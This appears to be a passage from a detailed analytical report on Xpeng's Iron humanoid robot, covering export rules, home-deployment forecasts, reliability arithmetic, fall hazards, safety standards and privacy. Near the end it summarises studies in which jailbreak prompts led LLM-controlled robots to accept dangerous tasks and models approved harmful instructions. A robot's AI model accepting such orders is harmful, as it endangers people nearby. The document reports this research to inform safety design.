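| Complete legged robots | Any one of the limits on weight, speed, range and so on | No, because of the exemption for two-legged robots |
| Joint modules | More than 200 Nm and more than 100 Nm per kg, designed for a controlled robot | Probably not |
| Software | Designed for legged robots of any type, such as operating systems, simulators and training systems | Probably |
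| Technology | Designed for legged robots of any type, such as hands, sensors, motion control and navigation | Probably |

The text of the new rules therefore gives good support to Xpeng's view that it can still export complete robots. Xpeng vice-president Gu Jie said the company had checked Iron against the rules and that the robot complied, according to Cailianshe. Xpeng hasn't changed its date for global deliveries, Sina Tech reports. Customs could cause delays, since exporters must declare the specifications of goods that come close to the limits, and officials can hold a shipment while they ask questions about it.

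Gu Jie's assurance covers only complete robots. The controls on software and technology apply to all legged robots, including two-legged ones, and the announcement doesn't specify whether they apply to programs already installed on an exempt robot. Xpeng may need licences to give foreign developers its training tools or to share the design of Iron's hands with a factory abroad.

The rules could therefore affect subscriptions and the skills store more than sales of the robot. He Xiaopeng told Bloomberg that robots face fewer supply and regulatory limits than cars, according to 信報's *小鵬料機械人利潤5年內超過汽車*. That may still be true in China, where Xpeng will make its first deliveries. Abroad, it depends partly on how readily the commerce ministry grants licences for the software.

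## Could Iron be working in homes within one to two years?

A few Irons could be in homes by the end of 2028, but probably as trial machines that need a lot of help. The "one to two years" in the headlines comes from Brian Gu, Xpeng's co-president, who appears to have made it conditional on Iron first succeeding in commercial work, which it hasn't yet begun.

### What Brian Gu said

Gu told the American business broadcaster CNBC that he expects Iron to enter homes within one to two years and help with household chores, Kitson (2026) reports in *Chinese carmaker Xpeng to begin mass production of humanoid robot in 2027*. Poultney's TechRadar headline gives the same period, though the page's short description has Xpeng's robots doing chores "in a few years at most".

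The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 (2026) published a longer, more cautious quotation in Bengali translation. There, the one to two years begin after Iron has worked successfully in commercial settings, and Xpeng could then perhaps start thinking about sending robots into homes. A company at that stage may still be years from selling a household robot. The translation may have changed the wording a little, but TecStudio's *XPENG prevê robôs humanoides fazendo tarefas domésticas em até dois anos* (2026) likewise reports that a home version depends on the results of the shop trials, and adds that it has no firm timetable.

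TecStudio names laundry and dishes as the chores. It took the story from Android Headlines, which cited CNBC. Gu doesn't mention any particular chore in the quotes bdnews24 published, so the examples may have come from a journalist.

Outlets also give Gu different titles. CNA called him "vice-chairman and president" in October, while others call him "co-president" or only "vice-chairman".

His condition puts home use later than the headlines suggest. If Xpeng judged the shop trial a success by mid-2027, the one to two years would end between mid-2028 and mid-2029. If it first waited for a year of experience with outside customers, who are due to receive robots in the second half of 2027, the period would end between late 2029 and late 2030.

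### How the forecast has changed

In March 2025, Gu thought household humanoids might be five years away, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xpeng says robotics industry will get bigger than automotive sector*. At the AI Day that November, Xpeng planned to start with guided tours and shopping assistance "rather than immediate household or factory use", CGTN reported. He Xiaopeng said the same day that household chores weren't yet the best use for a humanoid, according to GMT8 Press' *He Xiaopeng responds to the commercial landing scene of humanoid robots* (2025).

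Huang (2026) reports in *Xpeng Founder Steps In to Steer Robotics Business as Humanoid Mass Production* that by June 2026, Xpeng was aiming for household deployments in 2028.

| Date | Source of the forecast | When Iron would reach homes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Brian Gu | Perhaps in half a decade, so around 2030 |
| November 2025 | Xpeng | After commercial service, no date |
| June 2026 | Xpeng's plan | 2028 |
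| November 2026 | Brian Gu | One to two years, probably counted from success in commercial work |

He Xiaopeng has been more careful than the 2028 target implies. According to humanoid.guide's *Xpeng bets on Iron humanoid robot as it widens AI strategy*, he names laundry and cooking as eventual goals but expects robots to take over simple, repetitive jobs first. He considers household cleaning and care much harder.

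He has also rated humanoids on the car industry's scale of automation. Pandaily's *XPeng CEO He Xiaopeng Shares Vision for Humanoid Robots* reports that he put them at Level 2 and thought they would need Level 4 before they could truly enter households. A Level 2 car steers and brakes, but its driver has to watch the road constantly. A Level 4 car drives itself within set limits, such as one city, and doesn't need a person ready to take over. By this standard, a household robot has to do its chores without anyone watching.

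### The film of a mock home

Xpeng's best-known evidence for household ability is a short video it released on 24 November 2026, the day before the AI Day. 王 describes Iron in a mock home, picking up books, pouring wine into a glass and connecting itself to a power supply to charge.

These tasks are sensible choices. A book is heavy for its thickness, and its cover can swing open if the robot holds only one side. A wine glass is transparent, so cameras have trouble seeing its rim, and the bottle's weight shifts as the wine runs out. Iron has to line up two parts precisely to plug itself in, and its own hand may block its view. Charging may be the most useful of the three, because otherwise someone in the household would have to plug the robot in.

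The video leaves out most of what a buyer would want to know. Xpeng hasn't said how many attempts it filmed, how much wine Iron spilled or whether the robot did all three tasks in one run. It also hasn't said who opened the bottle and put the glass within reach.

The most important unknown is whether Iron had practised in that room. If Xpeng had recorded hundreds of teleoperated examples with the same bottle on the same table, the film would show that Iron can repeat a task it has learned, but not that it can do the task in a customer's kitchen, where the table and glasses are different and other objects may be in the way.

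### Why a home is harder than a showroom

A car showroom has a flat floor, wide aisles and large objects that stay where the staff put them, so Iron can learn one layout and use it for months. Every home has its own layout, and the people who live there move chairs, close doors and leave bags in the hall. Iron can map a home by walking through it, but the map doesn't show which drawer holds the forks or whether the shirt on the chair is clean.

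Iron's hand skills are still at an early stage, and many household objects are soft or fragile. Unlike a cup, a shirt takes a new shape every time a robot picks it up, and its folds hide the sleeves and collar.

Clutter makes even simple tasks harder for robots. In *OK-Robot* (2024), Peiqi Liu and colleagues tested a one-armed wheeled robot in ten New York homes, where it had to pick up objects and put them somewhere else. It succeeded 58.5% of the time in the homes as they were, and about 82% after the researchers tidied up. The first figure was good for its time, since the robot had never seen these homes before, but a family mainly wants a robot that can work in an untidy home.

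Stairs are a bigger problem in houses than in the single-floor flats where most people in China's cities live. Xpeng says Iron can climb stairs, but carrying a full laundry basket up them is harder because the load shifts the robot's balance and hides the steps from its forward cameras. If Iron stopped halfway up, the family would have to move a 62 kg robot.

Children and pets move suddenly and don't follow instructions. A child may hang on the robot's arm, and a cat may sleep in the laundry basket. This creates a risk of injury and means the room can change in the middle of any task.

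Showroom staff can restart a robot or steer it away from a corner, but a home has no technician, and the buyer probably wanted the robot to reduce housework. TecStudio reports that Gu told CNBC the hardest problem is combining walking, talking and using the hands without the robot falling or losing its focus. A robot guide in a shop can often do these things one at a time, but a robot that carries plates to the kitchen while a child asks it questions has to do all three at once.

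The shop trial will therefore test only some of the skills a household robot needs. Iron could spend a year answering questions and leading customers to cars without doing chores such as folding clothes.

### How small errors add up

Most chores consist of many short steps. If clearing a table means moving ten items, and for each one the robot has to find it, grasp it, carry it, put it down and return, the chore has 50 steps. Suppose every step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and one failure spoils the chore. The chance of finishing is:

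0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

So a robot that almost never fails at a single step would clear the table only about 61% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

To finish a 50-step chore 99% of the time, the robot could fail at no more than about one step in 5,000. Iron's published results fall far short of this. In the *IronMind* experiments, it succeeded in 55% of its attempts with unfamiliar objects, grips or instructions. At that rate, it would complete five such tasks in a row about 5% of the time.

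The formula underestimates how often a robot will succeed if it can correct its mistakes. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten failures, a 99% success rate per step becomes 99.9%, and it clears the table 95% of the time. *Robot Utility Models* (2024), by Haritheja Etukuru and colleagues, shows that retrying can work in practice. Their robots did five simple tasks, such as opening drawers and picking up paper bags, in places they had never seen. When an AI model checked the camera images and prompted a retry after a failure, the success rate rose from about 74% to 90%.

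But a robot can't retry a dropped wine glass. It also has to notice that something went wrong, which is hard when a fork slides behind the dishwasher rack. Real failures also tend to share causes. If Iron can't see a family's black plates on their black worktop, it will fail there every evening, however good its average across many homes.

### What robots have done in homes so far

One of the best tests in unfamiliar homes comes from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops general models for robots. In *π0.5* (2025), its researchers trained a model on data that included about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots in about 100 homes. They tested it in three homes that weren't in the training data, on chores such as putting dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket.

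The researchers also varied the number of homes in the training data. A model trained on about 100 homes did roughly as well as one trained in the test homes. This suggests that a robot may not need to train in every customer's home, which would help Xpeng. However, the scores gave credit for each completed part of a chore, so they don't show how often the robot finished a whole chore. The robots also had wheels and simple grippers, so they didn't have to balance on two legs or control ten fingers.

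Longer chores have been much harder. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest run by Stanford researchers, set 50 household tasks in simulated homes and gave teams 10,000 teleoperated examples to learn from. The winning team scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. Robot models have improved quickly since then, so the score is only a baseline for judging what they can do in late 2026.

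Figure released a more impressive demonstration in January 2026. In a four-minute video, its humanoid walked around a full-size kitchen, unloading and reloading a dishwasher. The company counted 61 separate actions, all without human help. At 99% success per action, a robot would complete such a run only 54% of the time, so one success doesn't rule out quite a high failure rate. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, had said in February 2025 that the company would begin testing in homes that year, but the video doesn't show how any such tests went.

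NEO, the soft-bodied home robot from 1X, is the clearest documented case of a home robot getting human help. For chores that NEO hasn't learned, an owner can book a 1X employee to control it remotely. 1X opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month, and planned the first American deliveries for 2026.

Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch, and a person remotely controlled everything she saw it do. It took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby fridge and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A capable human was making the decisions, so these times reflect the robot's body as well as its software. Better AI would remove the need for an operator, but it wouldn't by itself make the hands faster.

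Companies can thus sell robots for the home before the robots can do chores alone. UBTech has also opened preorders for a household humanoid, the U1, according to eWeek's *XPENG CEO Leads Humanoid Robot Push as Mass Production Nears*. Preorders and deliveries measure demand and production, not how well the robots work. To judge that, a buyer would need to know how many hours a robot works before it needs human help, and who provides that help.

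### The case for optimism

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, thinks household robots could improve quickly once they are good enough to use. Each robot's experience would then improve the next version of the model, making the robots useful to more people. He also argues that chores are more forgiving than driving, because a robot that drops a shirt can pick it up and learn from the mistake, while a mistake on the road may be impossible to undo.

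His company's paper *π\*0.6* (November 2025) provides some evidence for this. Robots practised tasks while people stepped in to correct them. A second network estimated whether each action had brought the task closer to success, and the main model learned to prefer the actions that had. On some of the hardest tasks, the robots completed more than twice as many attempts in a given time and failed about half as often. One robot folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

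Falling prices would also help by putting more robots in homes, where they could gather the experience that Levine wants. NEO's launch price was less than half the minimum He Xiaopeng has given for Iron.

Even so, Levine's forecast is later than Gu's. In September 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that five years, or around 2030, was a reasonable median estimate for robots that could run a household by themselves. Because he has a financial interest in optimism, his later date is a useful check on Xpeng's.

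### The case for doubt

Ken Goldberg, also a roboticist at Berkeley, argues that robots have far too little data. In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Robots have no comparable collection of recorded movements. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful while they collect that data.

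A larger fleet would gather experience much faster. Counted round the clock, 100,000 years is about 880 million hours. By a rough calculation, 20,000 Irons each working 3,000 hours a year would need almost 15 years to gather that much experience, while a million would need less than four months. Robots may not need nearly as much data as language models, because they can start from models already trained on images and text. But hours spent greeting customers would do very little to teach a robot to fold sheets.

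Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, raises a different objection in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argues that people handle objects largely by touch, but companies are trying to teach robots the same skills from video, which doesn't record touch. More video wouldn't fix this. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since he now runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots.

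Brooks's argument partly applies to Iron, because Xpeng relies heavily on video of people, though the robot's hands have touch sensors. Physical Intelligence's folding robots are evidence against the strongest version of his claim, because they learned to handle cloth with cameras and simple grippers. Tasks that depend on feeling a slip or a snag, such as washing a greasy glass, would test the claim better.

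### A first robot, a useful robot and a common one

Xpeng could put a first Iron in a home at any time by choosing an employee's flat, sending an engineer along and helping the robot remotely. Kitson reports that Gu hopes to sell tens of thousands of robots in 2027. That is far more than comparable companies managed in their first year of volume production. If Xpeng sold 20,000 and the 2% not meant for business partners all went to households, 400 homes would get one. A trial of that size in 2028 is plausible if the families accept the safety risks and the loss of privacy.

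Whether Iron would be useful depends on how much time it saves. Suppose a household's daily chores take a person two hours and consist of 500 steps, and each time the robot fails, someone loses five minutes. If it succeeded at 95% of the steps, it would fail 25 times a day, and dealing with the failures would take slightly longer than doing the chores by hand. At 99%, it would fail five times and still save about an hour and a half.

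A household robot can therefore be useful well before it is reliable, which supports Levine's view, but only if the owner is at home and willing to be interrupted. For someone who leaves for work and expects a clean kitchen in the evening, five failures a day could leave most of the chores unfinished. That customer needs something close to He Xiaopeng's Level 4, and neither Iron's published results nor the film of the mock home suggests that the robot will get there by 2028.

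Price also limits who would find Iron useful. Spread over five years, RMB 300,000 comes to about RMB 82 for each hour of chores in this example, before repairs and subscriptions. A part-time cleaner in a large Chinese city usually charges less and is more dexterous.

Household humanoids are very unlikely to be common within two years. Huang cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that sales of humanoids in China will grow from 28,000 in 2026 to 262,000 in 2030 and 2.6 million in 2035. China has nearly 500 million households, so even if every humanoid sold in 2030 went to a home, only about one household in 1,900 would get one that year. Businesses will probably buy many of them.

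## Is Iron safe to be near, and what happens to what it records?

Iron's most serious physical hazard is its weight. The robot needs power to stay upright, and a fall could badly injure a small child. Xpeng has described sensible protections, but it hasn't published test results for them or announced a safety certificate. It has also promised that private data will never leave the robot, which is hard to reconcile with its plan to improve Iron using data from robots at work.

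### Why an emergency stop can cause a fall

When somebody presses the emergency stop on a factory robot arm, the machine cuts power to its motors, brakes lock its joints, and its bolted base keeps it from tipping over. Iron, however, stands on two feet, and its motors have to adjust many times a second to keep it balanced. Without power, its knees and ankles go slack, and it collapses or tips over within a second or two.

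IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows gentler stops than an immediate power cut, which it calls a category 0 stop. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine has stopped. For Iron, a category 1 stop could mean crouching or sitting down before the motors switch off.

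Crouching takes time, which is a problem if the robot's hand is squeezing somebody's finger. A good emergency stop might therefore relax the hands at once but keep the legs working until the robot is on the ground. Xpeng hasn't explained what Iron does when someone presses its stop button.

### How hard Iron could hit a child

If Iron's centre of mass drops 0.9 metres, the fall releases:

62 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 550 joules

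If Iron toppled over and its centre of mass fell all the way to the floor, the fall would release about 550 joules, as much as a 10 kg suitcase falling 5.6 metres. The true figure is a little lower, perhaps 490 joules, because the robot's trunk is thick enough to keep its centre of mass about 10 cm off the floor.

A child wouldn't necessarily take all of this energy. Suppose Iron tips over like a stiff pole towards a one-metre-tall child standing one metre away. Its shoulder reaches the child's head when the robot has tipped 45 degrees. By then the fall has released about 160 joules, and the shoulder is moving at about 3 metres a second (11 km/h). A child lying on the floor could be hurt much more badly, because the robot's head would come down at about 7 metres a second (25 km/h).

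ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robot arms that work beside people, suggests limiting brief contact to roughly 0.1 to 3 joules, depending on the part of the body. Adults start to feel pain at those limits, so a harder blow doesn't always injure, but 160 joules is more than 50 times the highest limit.

Iron's padding can't absorb much of such a blow. It would have to push back with an average force of 8,000 newtons, the weight of about 800 kg, to absorb 160 joules in 2 cm. The robot would more likely knock a standing child over, which would lower the force of the collision, but the child would then also hit the floor.

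### What each of Xpeng's protections does

Gasgoo reports the safety features that He Xiaopeng listed at the 2026 AI Day. The last two columns are inferences from what each feature normally does.

| Feature | What it should prevent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Balance control | A push or slip that ends in a fall | A very hard push, or a joint that fails |
| Self-check after a fall | A damaged robot getting up and falling again | The first fall |
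| Rear sensing | Stepping back into somebody | A small child below the sensors' view |
| Duplicate communications | One broken link cutting off control | A fault that affects both links |
| Keeping its grip in a collision | Dropping a glass or a hot drink | Holding on to a hand that it should release |
| Stopping by app, button or remote | A robot that nobody can stop | A stop that makes the robot fall |

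Balance control matters most. A robot can resist a light push by pressing down with its toes or heels, and a stronger one by swinging its trunk and arms. Beyond that, it has to take a step. In a simple model of walking, the length of that step is:

d = v × √(h/g)

Here v is the speed that the push gives the centre of mass, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If a push sets Iron moving at 1 metre a second, it needs to take a step of about 30 cm. If a shelf or a crawling baby is in the way, Iron has no good option, even with excellent software.

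The stop controls suit different emergencies. If finding a phone and opening the app takes ten seconds, a robot walking at 1 metre a second covers 10 metres. A button on the body is quicker, but pressing it brings a person within reach of the arms and into the path of a fall. The remote avoids both problems as long as somebody is carrying it. Shop staff can carry it, but in a home it could easily end up in a drawer.

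In 2025 Xpeng also claimed that Iron had indoor automatic emergency braking, TechNode reported. The term comes from cars, which stop by slowing their wheels, but a walking robot has to put a foot out in front and push back against its own motion. If Iron takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 0.7 metres to stop from 1 metre per second, and 0.23 metres from half that speed. Gasgoo's 2026 list doesn't include braking, so it is unclear whether the production Iron has it.

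Solid-state cells are meant to reduce the risk of fire. The liquid in an ordinary lithium-ion cell is flammable. If damage causes a short circuit, the cell heats up until its materials react and release more heat, a process called thermal runaway that can spread to neighbouring cells. The solid that replaces this liquid can't leak and is usually much harder to ignite, which is useful in a robot that could fall on its battery.

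XPENG claimed "ultimate safety" for the 2025 Iron's all-solid-state battery. That goes too far, because a solid-state cell can still short-circuit and overheat, and a 750 watt-hour battery, a plausible size for Iron, stores about 5,000 times the energy of the fall. The safety benefit would be smaller if the production cells contain some liquid electrolyte. Crush and puncture tests on the finished battery would be better evidence of safety than the "all-solid-state" label.

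### Falls and injuries so far

An Iron fell on stage at the MixC shopping mall in Shenzhen on 31 January 2026. *China's Xpeng humanoid robot faceplants during public debut* (Ngo, 2026) describes how it walked to the centre of the stage, turned to the crowd and lost its balance as it lifted an arm. Staff rushed forward, but it fell face first. *Xpengs first humanoid robot falls and fails to get up during debut* (The Standard) reports that it couldn't get up by itself.

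TechNode's *Xpeng's humanoid robot IRON falls at debut* (2026) reports that He Xiaopeng responded to the fall on social media by comparing the robot to children learning to walk. An Xpeng vice-president said the fall had eased suspicions that a human performer was involved. The comparison is fair as a description of learning, but it understates the danger. An 11 kg toddler whose centre of mass drops 40 cm releases about 43 joules, less than a tenth of what Iron releases when it falls.

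Futurism's *I Get Knocked Down* (2026) describes footage in which somebody breaks the robot's fall and three people then drag it away. People naturally try to catch a falling robot, which puts them under its weight. Xpeng would need to teach its shop staff and families to step back instead. The fall happened months before Xpeng presented the production Iron, so it doesn't show how often the new version falls.

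Days after the Shenzhen fall, an elderly spectator at a humanoid demonstration in Chengdu collided with a robot and went to hospital. The name of the robot's maker is not public. Witnesses quoted in the Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* said the spectator had been trying to avoid the approaching robot. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in an international database of AI incidents, attributes the injury to a malfunction. The witnesses' account would also fit a robot that was working normally but came too close.

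In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure, alleged in a lawsuit that the company had dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied this and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

Nobody can calculate an injury rate from a handful of cases like these. That would also require the number of hours humanoids have spent near the public, which makers don't generally publish.

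### Which safety standards apply

The safety standard closest to Iron's planned work is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 2014 edition covers personal care robots. A new edition will cover service robots in personal and commercial use, so it would apply to a showroom guide as well as a household helper. In June 2026, ISO listed the new edition as a final draft awaiting approval.

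IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports an objection from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Lee says the update covers identifying hazards, assessing risks and different uses, but sets no limits and proposes no test methods. If Lee is right, two companies could both follow it and still disagree on how hard a robot may bump into a child.

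A separate ISO project, 25785-1, directly addresses robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". But it applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it would cover Iron's old job on the assembly line but not its new one in a shop. ISO refers makers of other mobile robots to standards such as ISO 13482. Novanta, a parts supplier that takes part in the work, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that the project started in July 2025 with a three-year timetable, which would end in mid-2028.

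Aaron Prather of ASTM, an American standards organisation, pointed to the same gap in his 2025 talk *The Future of Humanoid Standards*. He argued that existing standards overlook active balancing and untrained users. Shoppers and children are untrained, and they can't be expected to know how far a robot falls.

China is moving faster. In February 2026 it released a framework for humanoid standards that includes a part on safety and ethics (Xinhua, *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI*, 2026). A draft guideline in August proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028 (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

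The first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. The parts on motion control and handling objects are voluntary, according to 金融界's *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准，首批6项已发布并将于2027年4月1日起实施* (2026). Xpeng plans to put Iron in its shops in the first quarter of 2027, so the trial should begin before the standards apply.

Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives some of the requirements. The standards recommend that a humanoid move at no more than 0.5 metres a second near people. It should also update its information about its own body at least 200 times a second and succeed in at least 90% of its attempts to grasp rigid objects with one arm.

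The speed limit would make collisions much milder, since a 62 kg robot moving at 0.5 metres a second has only about 8 joules of kinetic energy. It does little about falls, because a robot that topples over from standing still can release about 70 times as much energy.

On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids, covering subjects including electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, sensitive personal data and data recording (Stan, 2026, *Humanoid robot ethics standard*). The official notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (工业和信息化部, 2026), describes them as projects that still need approval. The public can comment until 9 December.

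| Standard | Status | Would it cover Iron in a shop or home? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, 2014 edition | In force | In personal care uses |
| ISO 13482, new edition | Final draft in June 2026 | Yes |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | No |
| China's first six humanoid standards | In force from 1 April 2027 | Yes, but at least two are voluntary |
| China's nine mandatory standards | Proposals | Probably, if the ministry adopts them |

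Xpeng hasn't announced a certificate for Iron under any of these standards. Some are still drafts or proposals, so Iron can't be certified under them yet. But makers of other service robots have obtained certificates under the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, so Xpeng could at least have an outside laboratory assess Iron's hazards before the shop trial.

### What Iron learns about people

Iron has to observe people to serve them. Its cameras and microphones pick up faces and voices, its skin senses touch, and the robot maps the places it walks through. It also remembers the people it meets, and He Xiaopeng says it understands them better the longer they interact. In a home, a few weeks of these memories could reveal who lives there, when they go out and where they keep their medicines.

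In November 2025, Xpeng said that Iron follows the "Three Laws of Robotics" and added a fourth, "Privacy data does not leave the robot". The Three Laws, from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey orders and protect themselves when this doesn't conflict with a higher law. Engineers can't install these laws as written, because a neural network has no built-in test for harm. The fourth law is easier to check, since data either leaves the robot or doesn't, but Xpeng hasn't defined private data.

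The "strong edge, weak cloud" design supports the promise because Iron does most of its computing on board, but the robot still connects to the cloud. Gasgoo also reports that a dedicated security key on the robot protects information. Such keys usually encrypt stored data, so a thief who removes the memory can't read it, but they don't stop the robot's own software from decrypting a recording and sending it elsewhere.

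### Can the promise survive the business plan?

Iron can receive software updates without sending out its recordings. Companies often collect fault reports after an update, but those can describe a failed motor without including pictures of the room. A basic subscription requires little more than proof that the customer has paid.

Token fees raise a privacy concern because they may mean that Iron sends difficult questions to a larger model in a data centre. Those requests would include the owner's words, and perhaps an image. Remote help from a technician would require live video. A program from the planned Skills Store could send out whatever Xpeng allows it to record.

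The promise is hardest to reconcile with training, because Xpeng wants to improve its models with data from working robots. Recordings of failures are especially useful for this, and in a home they would show the family's rooms and often the family. They are also small enough to send easily. At 4 megabits a second per camera, 30 seconds of video from all four cameras takes up 60 megabytes.

Xpeng could keep its promise by training on recordings from its data factory, its own shops and households that volunteer. It could also let each robot learn from its own recordings and send back only the changes to its model. This method, called federated learning, reduces the privacy risk but doesn't eliminate it. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed that such changes are sometimes enough to reconstruct the original training images.

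Shops raise a different problem, because most of the people Iron records there don't own the robot. In 2021 a Shanghai regulator fined one of Xpeng's sales companies RMB 100,000 for using shop cameras to collect more than 430,000 images of customers' faces without their consent. A robot that remembers visitors collects similar information, so Xpeng will need to give people a clear way to refuse.

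The proposed Chinese ethics standard would turn some of these promises into legal duties. Stan reports that a robot would have to obtain people's informed consent and protect their privacy automatically in places such as homes. It would also have to encrypt any face measurements and other biometric data it kept, and erase what it had saved after a fixed period. The erasure rule could conflict with Iron's long-term memory of people, depending on how long the period is.

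The draft would also require robots to identify themselves as robots for as long as they are on, have a one-touch control for their emotional mode, and get the user's confirmation before intimate contact. These rules are relevant to Iron because it has expressive eyes and warm hands, although a handshake may not count as intimate. Separate guidelines from the science ministry already call for ways to interrupt a robot manually and warn against emotional manipulation of children and elderly people, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026).

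Deleting everything quickly would leave investigators without the records they need after an accident. Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证”* (2026) quotes Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the industry ministry's humanoid standards committee, as saying that without trustworthy data it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a defect. The committee's lifecycle standard gives every robot a 29-character identity code and requires companies to erase a robot's data before recycling it. A sensible accident record could keep joint positions, forces and commands for some time but discard most video and sound.

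### Hacked robots and unsafe orders

Privacy promises also depend on keeping hackers out. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity. The two overlap in a humanoid, because someone who takes over the software also controls a 62 kg machine.

Researchers have found serious weaknesses in robots from Unitree, one of Xpeng's competitors. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless setup of several models, including the G1 humanoid. An attacker within radio range could take full control, and one compromised robot could infect others nearby. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems.

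The same month, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, a study led by the Spanish security company Alias Robotics, reported that a G1 sent data about its condition and sensors to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its user. Neither finding shows that Iron has the same faults, but this study shows that outsiders can check a maker's privacy claims by examining a robot's network traffic.

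An intruder may not need to break into the robot's systems if its language model accepts harmful requests. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Alexander Robey and colleagues tested three systems, including a commercial robot dog. Carefully worded prompts got the models to accept dangerous tasks that they had refused when asked directly.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Andrew Hundt and colleagues used no such tricks when they asked several language models to judge instructions for a robot. Every model approved at least one instruction that could cause serious harm, such as taking away a person's mobility aid. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may do better. But a harmless-sounding order can still be dangerous in a particular room, such as "Put the pan on the table" when the pan is hot and a toddler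 can reach it.

Because Iron's software is layered, Xpeng could add a small, separate program that limits speed and force near people, regardless of the commands from the dialogue model and planner. Engineers could test this program far more thoroughly than a large neural network. It would not prevent every danger, since Iron could still hand a child a knife while moving slowly and gently.

The stop controls also need protection. If the emergency stop simply cut the power, an attacker who could imitate the remote's signal could make Iron fall. Xpeng therefore has to authenticate the signal without making the button slow or unreliable.
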